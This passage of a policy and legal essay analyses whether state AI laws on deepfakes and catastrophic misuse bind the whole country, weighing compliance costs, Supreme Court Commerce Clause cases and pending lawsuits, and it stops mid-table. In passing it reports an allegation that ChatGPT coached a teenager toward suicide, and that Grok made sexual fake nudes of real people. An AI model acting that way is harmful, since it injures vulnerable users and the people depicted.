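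A defender of a state ban could answer that hardly anyone in another state loses anything of value if Grok stops making fake nudes. That is true of most such images and is a good reason to tolerate a narrow ban, but it is a weaker reason to tolerate one that also covers satire and pictures of consenting adults.

*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI disabled nudification for users in Minnesota rather than for everyone, and added location-based restrictions there. The company said its moderation of image-editing requests from the state rose by more than 10 percent. xAI could limit the change to Minnesota because a filter acts on each request as it arrives, when the company has some idea of where the user is. But a developer that has to test a model before release cannot test it for Minnesota alone.

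## How one state's rule comes to bind the whole country

Critics often call a state law de facto federal law when it changes a product everywhere. The phrase combines three complaints, about the state's authority, the company's costs and the public's lack of a vote, but some laws deserve only one of them.

### Authority, cost and representation

The complaint about authority is that a state claims power over acts outside its borders. If Iowa made it a crime for anyone anywhere to create a fake nude of an Iowan, it would be claiming power over a man in Oregon who had never visited Iowa. President Trump's December 2025 order relies partly on a version of this complaint. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), one of the order's grounds for challenging state AI laws is that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

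California's AI laws mostly avoid claiming such power. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that they apply based on where users are, regardless of where the company is based. If a Tokyo company has a popular image generator that is available to Californians, it must follow California's labelling law, but California does not regulate what it shows people in Japan.

The complaint about cost is that companies follow a state's rule everywhere because a single version of the product is cheapest. California has no power over what a company shows a user in Ohio. The company could legally drop California's labels there, but it keeps them because removing them would cost more.

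The complaint about representation is that people in Ohio then live under a rule made by legislators they cannot vote for. If Congress passed the same rule, this complaint would disappear, although the product and the company's costs would stay the same.

A California labelling law might change products in all fifty states without applying to anyone outside California, unlike Iowa's hypothetical law, which would apply to the man in Oregon but wouldn't change any company's product.

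### The company's choice

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, explain how the European Union's rules spread to other countries, and the same reasoning applies to states. A company that faces a new rule decides whether to stay in the market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell one product everywhere or keep two. These decisions come down to comparing three costs:

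- N, the cost of following the rule nationwide;
- V, the cost of keeping a separate version for the state;
- E, the profit the company would lose by leaving the state.

A company follows a state's rule nationwide when doing so costs less than making a separate version for that state or leaving it. If a separate version costs the least, people in other states notice no change. If leaving costs the least, the state's residents lose the product.

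N includes sales lost in other states because customers there dislike the restricted product, and it falls if they prefer it. V includes the cost of obeying the rule in the state, maintaining two products, and paying fines when the company misjudges where a user is. E depends mainly on the size of the state's market, so a company is much more likely to leave Wyoming than California. E can also include the cost of moving staff. New York's law on frontier models covers models developed partly in the state, so a developer with a laboratory there could not escape the law just by turning away New York customers.

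The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for a large developer and three possible rules in a large state.

| Rule | N | V | E | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | 5 | Not possible | 900 | Follow the rule nationwide |
| Switch off an image feature | 60 | 4 | 900 | Keep a separate version |
| Watermark images that cross state lines | 20 | 50 | 900 | Follow the rule nationwide |

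The safety plan resembles what SB 53 requires. The company cannot write a separate version for California because the plan describes how it manages a single model sold everywhere, and anyone in Ohio can read it. The company therefore has to choose between spending $5 million and losing $900 million.

Suppose a state bans a tool that edits photographs of clothed people to put them in swimwear. Removing the tool everywhere would cost the company that offers it $60 million in lost sales. Blocking it only in that state would cost $4 million, including the sales lost there, so the company does that, and people in other states, such as Ohio, can still use the tool.

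The watermark rule resembles AB 3211. The state fines the company whenever one of its unmarked images reaches a resident. Tracking images across state lines and paying fines for mistakes would cost $50 million, while marking every image would cost $20 million.

This last result depends on how legislators write the law. If the rule covered only images made by users in the state, V might fall from $50 million to $6 million, and the company would watermark only those images. The law would still target deceptive pictures, but it would no longer change what people in Ohio get. Siegmann and Anderljung were unsure whether the EU's rule on labelling realistic AI-made content would spread. Companies could cheaply extend the labels to other countries, and customers might welcome them, but keeping two versions would probably be cheap too.

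### Why the type of harm does not decide the reach

Suppose a state that wants to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as a nerve gas attack, orders chatbots to refuse certain chemistry questions from users within its borders. Filtering those users' questions would cost a company $4 million, while refusing the same questions nationwide would cost it $15 million in lost sales to chemists and students, so it would use the filter only in that state. Suppose another state wants to stop fake nudes and bans models trained on sexual images. Training a second model so that only that state got the restricted one would cost $300 million, while using the restricted model everywhere would cost $30 million, so the whole country would get the restricted model. With these invented figures, only the deepfake law binds the whole country.

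Whether a state's rule binds the whole country depends on which part of the product it regulates. A company can treat users and their requests differently in each state, but it cannot vary a model's training, its testing before release or a published plan in the same way. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that rules were more likely to spread if they forced a company to split its product into two versions early in development. They expected outright bans, and simple notices such as a disclaimer at the start of a chat, to spread much less.

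The type of harm can still affect which kind of rule legislators choose. If a filter applied only in California, a chemist in Sacramento could drive to Reno, get instructions for making nerve gas there and bring the gas back. A legislature that wants to prevent catastrophic misuse therefore has a strong reason to regulate the model itself. Local deepfake filters also miss some harm, since a man in Wisconsin can make a fake nude of a woman in Minnesota, but each failure usually harms far fewer people.

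So laws on catastrophic misuse will probably affect other states more often than deepfake laws do. A defender of the usual compromise can cite this as a rough generalisation, but anyone who objects to out-of-state reach itself should judge each law by how it applies to the product, and could accept the chemistry filter, for example.

### California's car emission rules

California's car emission rules are the best-known example of a state setting a national standard. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) use them as a warning about state AI legislation. Dean Ball was then a researcher at George Mason University, and Alan Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota.

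A car maker can build a separate version for California, and for years some did. But federal law lets other states adopt California's standards. As more states do so, fewer customers are left for the dirtier version, until it is no longer worth building.

California can set these standards only with a federal waiver, an exemption that is decades old (Beamer, 2026, *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*). The Trump administration has been trying to take this power away.

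In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency decided that Congress should review four of California's waivers under a procedure that lets the Senate repeal a regulation by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. California sued, arguing that a waiver is not a regulation. On 2 September a federal judge, Beryl Howell, temporarily blocked the agency (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). Congress had already used the procedure in 2025 to withdraw California's authority to ban petrol-powered vehicles after 2035, after lobbying by Toyota, General Motors and other manufacturers. California is challenging that decision too.

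The car rules are a poor precedent for state AI laws. Congress knowingly let one state set stricter rules for cars and ensured that manufacturers would face at most two standards. States don't need a waiver to regulate AI, because no federal law generally forbids it, so no federal agency checks a state's AI rule before it takes effect. Someone might reasonably accept California's influence over cars because Congress agreed to it, and still object to the same influence over AI.

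### How AI companies have responded to state laws

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary order against OpenAI in the state's lawsuit against the company. Scribner (2026) explains in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that OpenAI could respond by changing ChatGPT nationwide, adapting it for Florida with location-based restrictions, or withdrawing some services from the state.

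Uthmeier requests some changes that OpenAI could make for Florida users alone, such as keeping minors off ChatGPT or making it seem less human. But he also wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by an outside party. OpenAI does not develop models for Florida alone, so that order would affect customers in every state.

Companies have often kept separate versions of a product when a law concerned a single feature. In 2022 Meta turned off filters and avatars for users in Texas and Illinois because of those states' facial recognition laws. According to Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois* (2022), Meta did not believe the laws covered its technology, so the fear of a lawsuit can evidently be enough to make a company withdraw a feature. Google has kept an AI feature called Ask Photos out of the same two states. It has not confirmed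 why, but Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* notes that the feature relies on grouping faces and that Google had settled a Texas privacy suit for $1.4 billion.

xAI has used both nationwide and local restrictions for deepfakes. In January 2026 it said that it had stopped all users from having Grok's account edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block other content only where local law forbade it (PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). California had just opened an investigation, but Malaysia and Indonesia had already blocked Grok, so California was not the only source of pressure. Nor did the announcement satisfy the state. On 16 January its attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing intimate deepfakes, according to the California Attorney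 General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

The safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53 are the clearest example of a single national policy, since each covers a model sold across the country. California's new law on chatbots and children may also have national effects. Newsom signed it in September 2026 and named it Adam's Law for a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. It requires age verification, parental controls and help for users in crisis. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in negotiating it. The requirements don't apply to Anthropic because it does not allow users under 18.

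Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI executive, predicted that the law would "set the standard for AI youth safety moving forward". Her prediction is less certain than it would be for a safety plan, because a company could apply most of these protections only in California. But OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, before Newsom signed the law, and any of the required work it had already done would make the law less expensive to follow everywhere.

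PimEyes, a search engine that uses a photo of a person's face to find other pictures of them, withdrew from Illinois because of the state's privacy law. But a lawyer found that it still had images of Illinois residents in its data (Michigan Public, 2025). Withdrawal would do even less to protect a state from catastrophic misuse. If a developer stopped serving Californians, a terrorist in Nevada could still use its model to make a pathogen that spread to California.

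State rules probably spread more often than these examples suggest. When a company switches off a feature in Texas, users see a message and reporters write about it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that quietly follows one state's rule everywhere would have acted differently without it.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would probably become "the de facto national standard" because of the size of the state's market and the number of AI companies based there. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 history of preemption concluded that no outlier state was close to setting national policy across all of AI, and that most state rules covered particular uses. They could both be right, because Rinehart was predicting what would happen if California passed a comprehensive law. SB 53, which Newsom signed soon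 after Rinehart's prediction, does bind developers nationally, but it covers only a narrow part of AI and lets them choose their own safeguards.

### California and the nation's trade-off

In June 2024, when SB 1047 was before the California Assembly, Ball and Rozenshtein argued that a safety rule for AI models gives up some benefits to reduce some risks, and that people disagree about how much to give up. One person might accept a delay in finding new cancer drugs to make an engineered pandemic less likely, while another might not. Because most leading AI laboratories are in California, its legislature could make this choice for all Americans, most of whom have no vote there. They concluded that Congress should stop states from regulating how companies develop models, but let states regulate many uses of AI, such as hiring.

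Ball and Rozenshtein discussed the argument further with David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, on the podcast *Lawfare Daily* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Ball suggested that states could deal with deepfakes, and Rozenshtein said he did not think SB 1047 was unconstitutional. So their objection was that California should not make this decision, even if it had the power to.

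Dividing authority by a law's reach justifies something like the usual compromise better than the claim that national security belongs only to the federal government. It explains why Congress should handle rules on building models while states handle many deepfake laws. But it would also give Congress authority over a watermark rule like AB 3211, and a state could require a chemistry filter for its own residents.

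The location of the laboratories matters less than Ball and Rozenshtein suggest. Texas or New York can have influence similar to California's over the same developers by regulating any company with users in the state, as long as the state's market is too valuable to abandon. Having the laboratories could also make California too lenient, because it would lose jobs and tax revenue if the industry shrank. California's legislature weakened SB 53 after the tech industry lobbied against it.

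One reply is that Congress can override California. Rubenstein said that preemption is a political choice, and that every state can take part in it through its representatives in Congress. A voter in Ohio who dislikes California's rule can ask her senators to replace it, much as Congress overrode California's ban on petrol cars. The three frontier laws also let federal standards replace some state duties, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes.

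Ball and Rozenshtein had anticipated this reply, arguing that companies plan AI investments years ahead, so a bad state rule could do lasting damage before Congress removed it. Rubenstein's own example of data privacy supports them. Industry long resisted a federal privacy law, and about 14 states passed their own. Representatives of those states then refused to accept a weaker federal law, which made it harder for Congress to replace the state rules.

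How much this matters depends on how easily Congress could undo a rule's effects. A company could stop publishing safety plans the day after Congress overrode SB 53, and would have lost little. If a state had kept a medically useful model off the market for two years, Congress could lift the ban, but patients would already have gone without the model for that time. Congress's power to override state law is therefore a good answer to complaints about SB 53 but a weaker one to complaints about a state ban on releasing models.

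Another reply is that Californians also suffer from harms that begin elsewhere. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047, says that states have a "fundamental obligation to their citizens to keep them safe". An unsafe model from a laboratory in Seattle, where Californians cannot vote, could contribute to an attack on Los Angeles.

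Rozenshtein accepted this kind of reasoning for cars, because exhaust causes smog in Los Angeles, but he saw nothing particularly Californian about a biological catastrophe. That is a good reason to doubt that California has special insight into the danger, but not to doubt its interest in preventing it, since an epidemic is just as deadly in Los Angeles if it also kills people in Denver. California has used its car waivers to limit greenhouse gases, which affect the climate everywhere, so a strict version of Rozenshtein's test would rule out some of the car standards too.

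Rubenstein also argued that state laws can satisfy more people than a single national law, because conservative and liberal states can each have the rules they prefer. This is true of rules for an image feature that a company can switch off in one state, but not of model testing requirements and other rules that companies can only follow nationwide. Voters in other states then get California's rule even if they prefer a different one.

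The remaining reply is that California also makes a decision for other people when it does nothing. If no government regulates a powerful model, the company that built it decides how much risk people in Ohio will bear, and they have no vote in the company either. OpenAI now says something similar. In July 2026 Lehane wrote that democratic governments, not frontier laboratories alone, should make critical decisions about AI.

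Ball and Rozenshtein thought Congress's inaction might be a national decision. Senators had spent much of 2023 hearing from experts on catastrophic risk, and then published a plan that gave little priority to regulating models. Rozenshtein was willing to accept having no safety law if that was the national consensus. But a bill's failure is weak evidence of consensus, because a minority of senators can block most legislation even when the majority wants it.

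Rubenstein doubted that the public would accept a law that stopped states from regulating catastrophic risk and put nothing in place of their rules. The argument from representation is a good reason for Congress to choose the nation's trade-off, but a much weaker reason to displace state rules before Congress has chosen, because that would leave the choice to the companies.

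## Whether the Constitution forbids state laws with out-of-state effects

A company that objects to a state's AI rule can challenge it in federal court without waiting for Congress to override it. The challenge would rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, the implied limit on state interference with interstate commerce. Such suits have been hard to win since the Supreme Court decided National Pork Producers Council v. Ross in 2023. Most state laws on deepfakes and catastrophic misuse would probably survive one, though some could fail because of how legislators drafted them.

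### The three tests

Arnold & Porter's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, divides the case law into tests for discrimination against outsiders, control of commerce outside the state, and excessive burdens.

A state may not protect its own businesses from outside competition. In the 1930s New York barred out-of-state milk unless the farmer had received at least New York's minimum price. This took away the advantage of Vermont farmers who could produce milk more cheaply, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce the law. An Illinois law requiring AI developers to hire auditors based in Illinois would have the same defect.

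A state also may not directly control commerce wholly outside its borders. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Court struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block a company takeover he considered unfair. The law could apply even if none of the company's shareholders lived in Illinois. Four justices thought the law directly regulated other states' commerce, and a majority found that its nationwide reach burdened commerce too much.

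In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state beer companies promise not to charge more in Connecticut than in neighbouring states. Under that law, a brewer that wanted to cut its price in Massachusetts had to consider the effect on its Connecticut price. The Court wrote that a state may not pass a law whose "practical effect" is to control commerce beyond its borders. Taken literally, that principle would threaten any state rule that companies follow nationwide.

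The test for excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes in the state, although the grower already packed them just across the border in California. To comply, the grower would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant it didn't need, and the Court ruled in its favor. Under *Pike*, a law that treats everyone alike and serves a legitimate local purpose is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Courts tolerate a heavier burden for a more important purpose, but they also consider whether the state could achieve that purpose with less effect on other states.

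### The pork case

In November 2018, about 63 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 12. It banned the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs that had too little room to lie down, stand up, stretch their legs or turn around, or from the offspring of those pigs. Some farms kept pregnant pigs in close-fitting metal crates for 16 weeks.

The ban covered only meat sold in California, but the state imports almost all its pork and accounts for about 13 percent of the national market. Most of the farms that had to change were therefore in states such as Iowa and North Carolina.

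Two farming organisations sued. They estimated that new pig housing and lost productivity would cost farmers about $290 million to $348 million, and that production costs would rise by 9.2 percent, or about $13 a pig. They argued that most farmers would have to follow California's rule for all their pigs. Large processors cut up each pig and send the parts to different buyers, so keeping California's meat separate would be expensive. President Biden's Justice Department and 26 states supported the organisations.

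The farming organisations conceded that Proposition 12 did not discriminate, since it treated Californian pig farmers the same way. Relying mainly on *Healy*, they argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that *Healy* and similar cases were about laws that deliberately took away outsiders' competitive advantages. The Illinois law in *Edgar* had regulated deals with no connection to Illinois, whereas Proposition 12 applied only to pork that companies chose to sell in California. Gorsuch added that many ordinary state laws affect behaviour elsewhere, such as an income tax, which can lead people to move.

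The producers also argued that the law failed the *Pike* test, and this divided the justices on two points.

| Justices | Could a judge weigh this law's costs against its benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Result they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | California wins |
| Barrett | No | Yes | California wins |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | California wins |
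| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Lower court reconsiders |

Six justices thought judges could do the weighing, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost 5–4 because only four justices agreed with them on both points.

Gorsuch thought no legal rule could settle how a judge should compare farmers' costs with Californians' moral objection to cruelty. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought judges could make such comparisons, but they thought the producers had shown only that some farms might lose customers to farms willing to comply.

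Chief Justice John Roberts saw a difference between a law with some effects across state lines and one that forces producers to comply even if they do not want to sell in the state. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that other states might copy California and ban, for example, goods made by workers paid less than $20 an hour. He suggested that other parts of the Constitution might limit such laws, including the clause requiring states to respect one another's laws and judgments.

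The Court judged only the producers' complaint, before either side had presented evidence. A company with stronger facts might still win under *Pike*, and courts could still strike down a law like the one in *Edgar*.

### A safety plan, a watermark and a deepfake tool

No major state AI law fails the discrimination test, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, because none treats local companies better than outsiders. California can also defend its AI laws more easily than its pork law, because many of the developers they burden are based in the state. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools mostly burdens companies outside the state, but it does not protect any local industry from competition.

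The best argument for a duty to publish a safety plan, such as the one in SB 53, is that it costs a large developer little and may help officials find a serious danger. The best argument against SB 53 in particular is that, as drafted, it defines developers by their computing power and revenue and does not require them to do business in California. A laboratory in Texas that refused to serve Californians would still meet the definition, and a penalty against it would resemble Illinois's attempt to control takeovers in other states.

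A judge could avoid this problem by reading the law more narrowly, since California's courts presume that state statutes do not cover conduct outside California. New York's law avoids it by covering only models with a link to the state. The problem may never matter, because a large developer is unlikely to give up its customers in California.

A watermark mandate is fairly safe if it covers only image generators that people in the state can use. It is riskier if the state fines a company whenever an unmarked picture reaches a resident. The pork producers chose to sell their meat in California, whereas a Seattle company's picture can end up there because a user in Ohio posted it online.

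A 2025 Eighth Circuit ruling against a Minnesota law would help the company. The law limited what manufacturers could charge wholesalers for certain drugs. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) explain in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that it applied whenever the drug eventually reached someone in Minnesota, so it controlled the price of sales between companies in other states.

California could answer that a deceptive picture harms Californians wherever somebody made it, and that marking pictures costs little. But under *Pike*, courts also consider less burdensome alternatives, and the state could require marks only on pictures made by users in California. That would reduce the law's effect on Ohio, though it would miss some of the fakes Californians see.

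Conflicting watermark laws would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. A driver travelling between the two states needed two to four hours to change them. If California and Texas required watermarks that could not coexist in one file, a company would have a similar complaint, which would be far stronger than a complaint about the cost of obeying a single strict state.

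The commerce objection to a state ban on a deepfake tool is weakest when the company can switch off the tool in that state alone. xAI did this in Minnesota, so people in Iowa could still use the feature, while women in Minnesota gained some protection. The features that Minnesotans lose matter little to this objection because the dormant Commerce Clause concerns burdens on interstate commerce.

Developers who release open models that anyone can download have the best commerce argument against the ban. They cannot switch off a copy on a laptop in Minnesota, so if the state held them responsible for that copy, they might have to remove the feature for everyone. A company like xAI has a much better chance with its free-speech claim than with a commerce claim.

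### Whether the type of harm matters

The rules against discrimination and against controlling outside commerce apply in the same way to deepfakes and catastrophic misuse. Under *Pike*, however, a more important purpose can justify a heavier burden. Preventing a nerve gas attack is more important than preventing confusion over a fake picture, so a state should be able to place a heavier burden on outsiders to prevent the attack. The usual compromise does the opposite, letting states regulate deepfakes but not catastrophic misuse.

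Even if only local benefits count under *Pike*, California can claim a very large one from a rule against engineered pandemics, since an epidemic could kill many Californians. A critic could object that most of the people protected by such a rule live in other states, while most of the victims protected by a state's ban on fake nudes may live in that state. But the benefit to Californians doesn't depend on how many other people the rule protects. California would find it harder to show that its rule makes an epidemic less likely.

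Justice Amy Coney Barrett's vote might also depend on the type of harm. She declined to weigh farmers' costs against a moral objection to cruelty, but she might be more willing to weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it could prevent. In that case, five justices might be open to a challenge to an expensive state rule on frontier models, since Barrett and the four dissenters all thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden. A law against fake nudes protects people's dignity, which is closer to the moral interest she thought judges could not weigh.

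This is only a guess about one justice, and a state could still win when judges weigh its law's burdens against its benefits. But it is one reason a catastrophe law might be harder to defend under current law than a deepfake law.

### The argument over AI since 2025

Perault and Ramaswamy wrote their analysis for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit from lighter state regulation. They argue that states should punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the development of models to Congress. They propose that courts consider a law's costs and reach, as well as whether it makes products worse, disrupts the flow of commerce, or leaves companies no practical way to avoid its costs.

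Perault and Ramaswamy think three measures are vulnerable to constitutional challenge: Colorado's 2024 law, a California bill on automated decisions (AB 1018) and an early version of New York's RAISE Act. In their best example, a company builds an out-of-state developer's model into a service for New Yorkers. The developer might be liable in New York even if it had forbidden anyone to use the model there.

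Other parts of their case are weaker. They stress the cost to start-ups, but the main duties in the three states' frontier laws apply only to large developers. They cite an estimate that AB 1018 might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that estimate was for California's own local agencies. They also write that the four dissenters in *Ross* would have invalidated Proposition 12, but Roberts wanted the lower court to reconsider the case.

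a16z's *The Evidence Gap* also acknowledges a practical difficulty for anyone who brings such a challenge, arguing that judges need better evidence about the costs and benefits of state AI laws, and help interpreting it. That is a sensible proposal, but until the evidence exists, its absence mainly hurts the companies, which have to show that a law's burden is clearly excessive.

Several critics of state regulation argue that AI differs from pork. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* notes that pork producers had many ways to limit the disruption to their business. Frazier writes that "a pig is a pig" however the farmer raises it, but that a model trained under one state's rules is a different product from one trained under another's.

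This is a serious argument against a state law that dictates how developers train their models, though not against a duty to publish a safety plan. But the pork producers made a similar complaint and lost, although Kavanaugh, who sided with them, accepted that they could not practically separate the pigs bound for California from the rest or give up the state's customers.

Frazier also argues that the states are equal under the Constitution, so California's large economy should not give it power over people elsewhere. In *Ross*, Gorsuch used the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that if courts struck down laws because a state's market was too valuable for companies to leave, voters in large states would have less power over what local shops sell than voters in small states. Gorsuch's version is more useful to a judge because it does not make a law's validity depend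 on how many customers a state has, though Frazier's concern is reasonable for Congress to consider.

The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* discusses Kavanaugh's suggestion that other parts of the Constitution also limit a state's reach. It argues that a state is not exempt from those limits just because it believes its law will help the whole country. If courts agreed, a state that directly regulated outsiders could not defend its law by arguing that the law might prevent a catastrophe. But this would not affect laws like Proposition 12, which regulate only what companies choose to sell in the state.

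The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a different test, which separates laws that merely burden interstate commerce from laws that structurally obstruct it. The test is based on a 1925 case in which Washington State refused a man permission to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland because other companies already served the route. Under this test, a state licence that officials could refuse would be much easier to challenge than a duty to publish a plan, because any developer that complies with the duty can enter the market.

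Defenders of state laws reply that critics rely on outdated assumptions about the internet. In 1997 a federal judge in New York struck down a state law against sending minors harmful material online, because publishers could not tell where their readers were. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* points out that companies can now locate their users and change features state by state. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring some pornography sites to check visitors' ages. That was a free-speech case, but according to the essay, it shows that the Court recognizes the internet has changed.

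This is a strong defence of a local ban on a deepfake tool. It helps less with rules about training or testing, which a company can only follow nationwide. For those rules, states have to rely on *Ross*, which does not require them to show that a company can keep its products separate.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues more generally that the burdens online regulation places on people in other states are often justified, and that courts should strike down only laws whose out-of-state burdens clearly exceed their benefits to the state's residents. This test is close to what *Pike* already requires. It would protect many state AI laws, but not one that imposed large national burdens for a trivial local gain.

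Critics have also used the commerce argument against deepfake laws. The advocacy group Alliance for the Future told the Justice Department in *AFTF's Comment on State Laws Having Adverse Effects* that California's labelling law, SB 942, could set a de facto national standard. The group's position is at least consistent, since it objects to a law's reach even when the law is about deepfakes.

### Commerce claims in court

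The Trump administration planned to make arguments of this kind in court. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Attorney General Pam Bondi created an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the president's policy. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* lists the commerce claim in the president's order among the expected grounds.

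xAI made a commerce claim in April, when it sued to block Colorado's law on AI discrimination, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. It also relied on free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, but it concentrated on a different issue. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes its attack on an exemption for AI systems meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department argued that the exemption allowed companies to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race.

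Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes an official who accused Colorado of forcing companies to put "woke DEI ideology" into their products. That complaint is about what the law required, so it would apply equally to a federal law with the same content. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force.

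Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. The state had repealed it by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), so the case is unlikely to settle whether the law violated the Commerce Clause.

xAI's other suits against states have not tested the issue either. AI Challenge Watch lists only free-speech grounds for its case against Minnesota's nudification ban. A commerce claim there would have been difficult, given that xAI could switch off the feature in one state.

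xAI is also fighting a California law that requires developers to disclose what data they used to train their models. A judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California defended the law by citing an important public interest in transparency. Of these cases, this one most resembles a challenge to a duty to publish a safety plan. It suggests that free-speech law, which limits what the government can make a company say, may threaten such a duty more than limits on out-of-state effects do.

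As of early December 2026, no court is widely reported to have struck down a state AI law under the dormant Commerce Clause. Some of these laws may still be invalid, since they are new and companies have rarely made the argument. But people who call state AI laws unconstitutional because of their national effects are predicting how courts will rule, and *Ross* counts against that prediction.

### Constitutional laws that a state should not pass

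Iowa farmers who had to rebuild their barns could not vote on California's Proposition 12. The Court did not treat this as a reason to strike the law down, because the dormant Commerce Clause protects trade between states and does not give people a vote on every law that affects them. Justice Gorsuch told the producers to take their case to Congress, where every state has representatives.

A person can therefore accept that SB 53 is constitutional and still object that California should not decide how much AI risk the whole country accepts. Ball and Rozenshtein made this objection to SB 1047. It is for legislators and voters to weigh, because they may consider questions that a judge may not, such as whether Californians have different values from other Americans.

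Premise 4 in the argument for the compromise, the objection to state laws that bind the whole country, is therefore mostly wrong as a statement of constitutional law. It can still be a reason for a state to hold back, but *Ross* gives no ground for applying it only to catastrophic misuse. Someone who thinks Californians should not decide how developers in Texas manage the risk of a biological attack also has to explain why Californians may decide how those developers label pictures.

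Congress could make the type of harm legally relevant, which it currently is not. Congress can permit state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause, as long as it does so clearly, because the doctrine rests on Congress's own power over commerce. It could authorise state watermark laws while overriding state laws on catastrophic misuse. Courts would then have to treat the two kinds of law differently, even if Congress had no good reason for the distinction.

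## Rules for models, rules for uses, and the lines federal proposals draw

The usual compromise divides AI laws by the harm they prevent. The main alternative for Congress is to divide them by what they regulate, with the federal government setting the rules for building AI models and the states policing how people use them. This approach treats a fake video and a nerve gas attack alike, so nobody has to decide which harms threaten national security. The two approaches sometimes lead to different results, and federal proposals since 2025 have relied sometimes on one and sometimes on the other.

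### Models, uses and conduct

In their 2024 essay, Ball and Rozenshtein distinguished three kinds of AI law. A model-level rule governs how a company develops, tests or releases a model. Their main example was SB 1047. They also included licensing schemes, mandatory technical standards and most laws that make a developer liable for what its users do. A use-level rule covers AI in a particular setting, such as a classroom or an insurance company. A conduct-level rule covers what people do, whether or not they use AI.

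Suppose a con artist clones a man's voice and tricks his mother into wiring money. A conduct-level rule punishes the con artist for fraud. A use-level rule might forbid telemarketers from using cloned voices. A model-level rule might require the developer to show, before releasing the cloning system, that it will not copy a voice without the speaker's consent.

Ball and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to displace state rules on AI models themselves. They compared models to electrical outlets and mobile phones, which do not have to meet different technical standards in different states. The outlet comparison supports their case less than they suppose, because states arrived at one standard without a federal ceiling, through state and local adoption of the privately written National Electrical Code.

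Brian Chau published a draft preemption bill with Ball and a third writer in 2024. In his newsletter, From the New World, Chau explained that the bill would stop states from passing laws like SB 1047 but leave "misuse" alone, so states could set their own standards on fraud, deepfakes and AI in fields such as medicine. If someone misused a model to hurt another person, courts would presume that the user was responsible, but the user could rebut this by showing that the model itself had failed.

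Chau's political reason for leaving uses to the states was that established industries preferred the existing rules and would fight a bill that displaced them. The draft also cited federal expertise in national security, but as a reason to displace state rules on models generally, without singling out catastrophic misuse.

The presumption that users are responsible for misuse works better for deepfakes than for catastrophes. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague can pay her damages or go to prison. Someone who poisons a city may be dead or penniless by the time a court assigns blame, and the threat of a lawsuit would not have deterred him. If only the developer can prevent the attack, a law that mainly holds users responsible gives victims little protection until Congress regulates developers.

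### Four laws sorted by harm and by level

The table classifies four kinds of state law by the harm they address and by what they regulate, and shows which government would be in charge under each principle.

| | Rule for the model or product | Rule for people's conduct |
|---|---|---|
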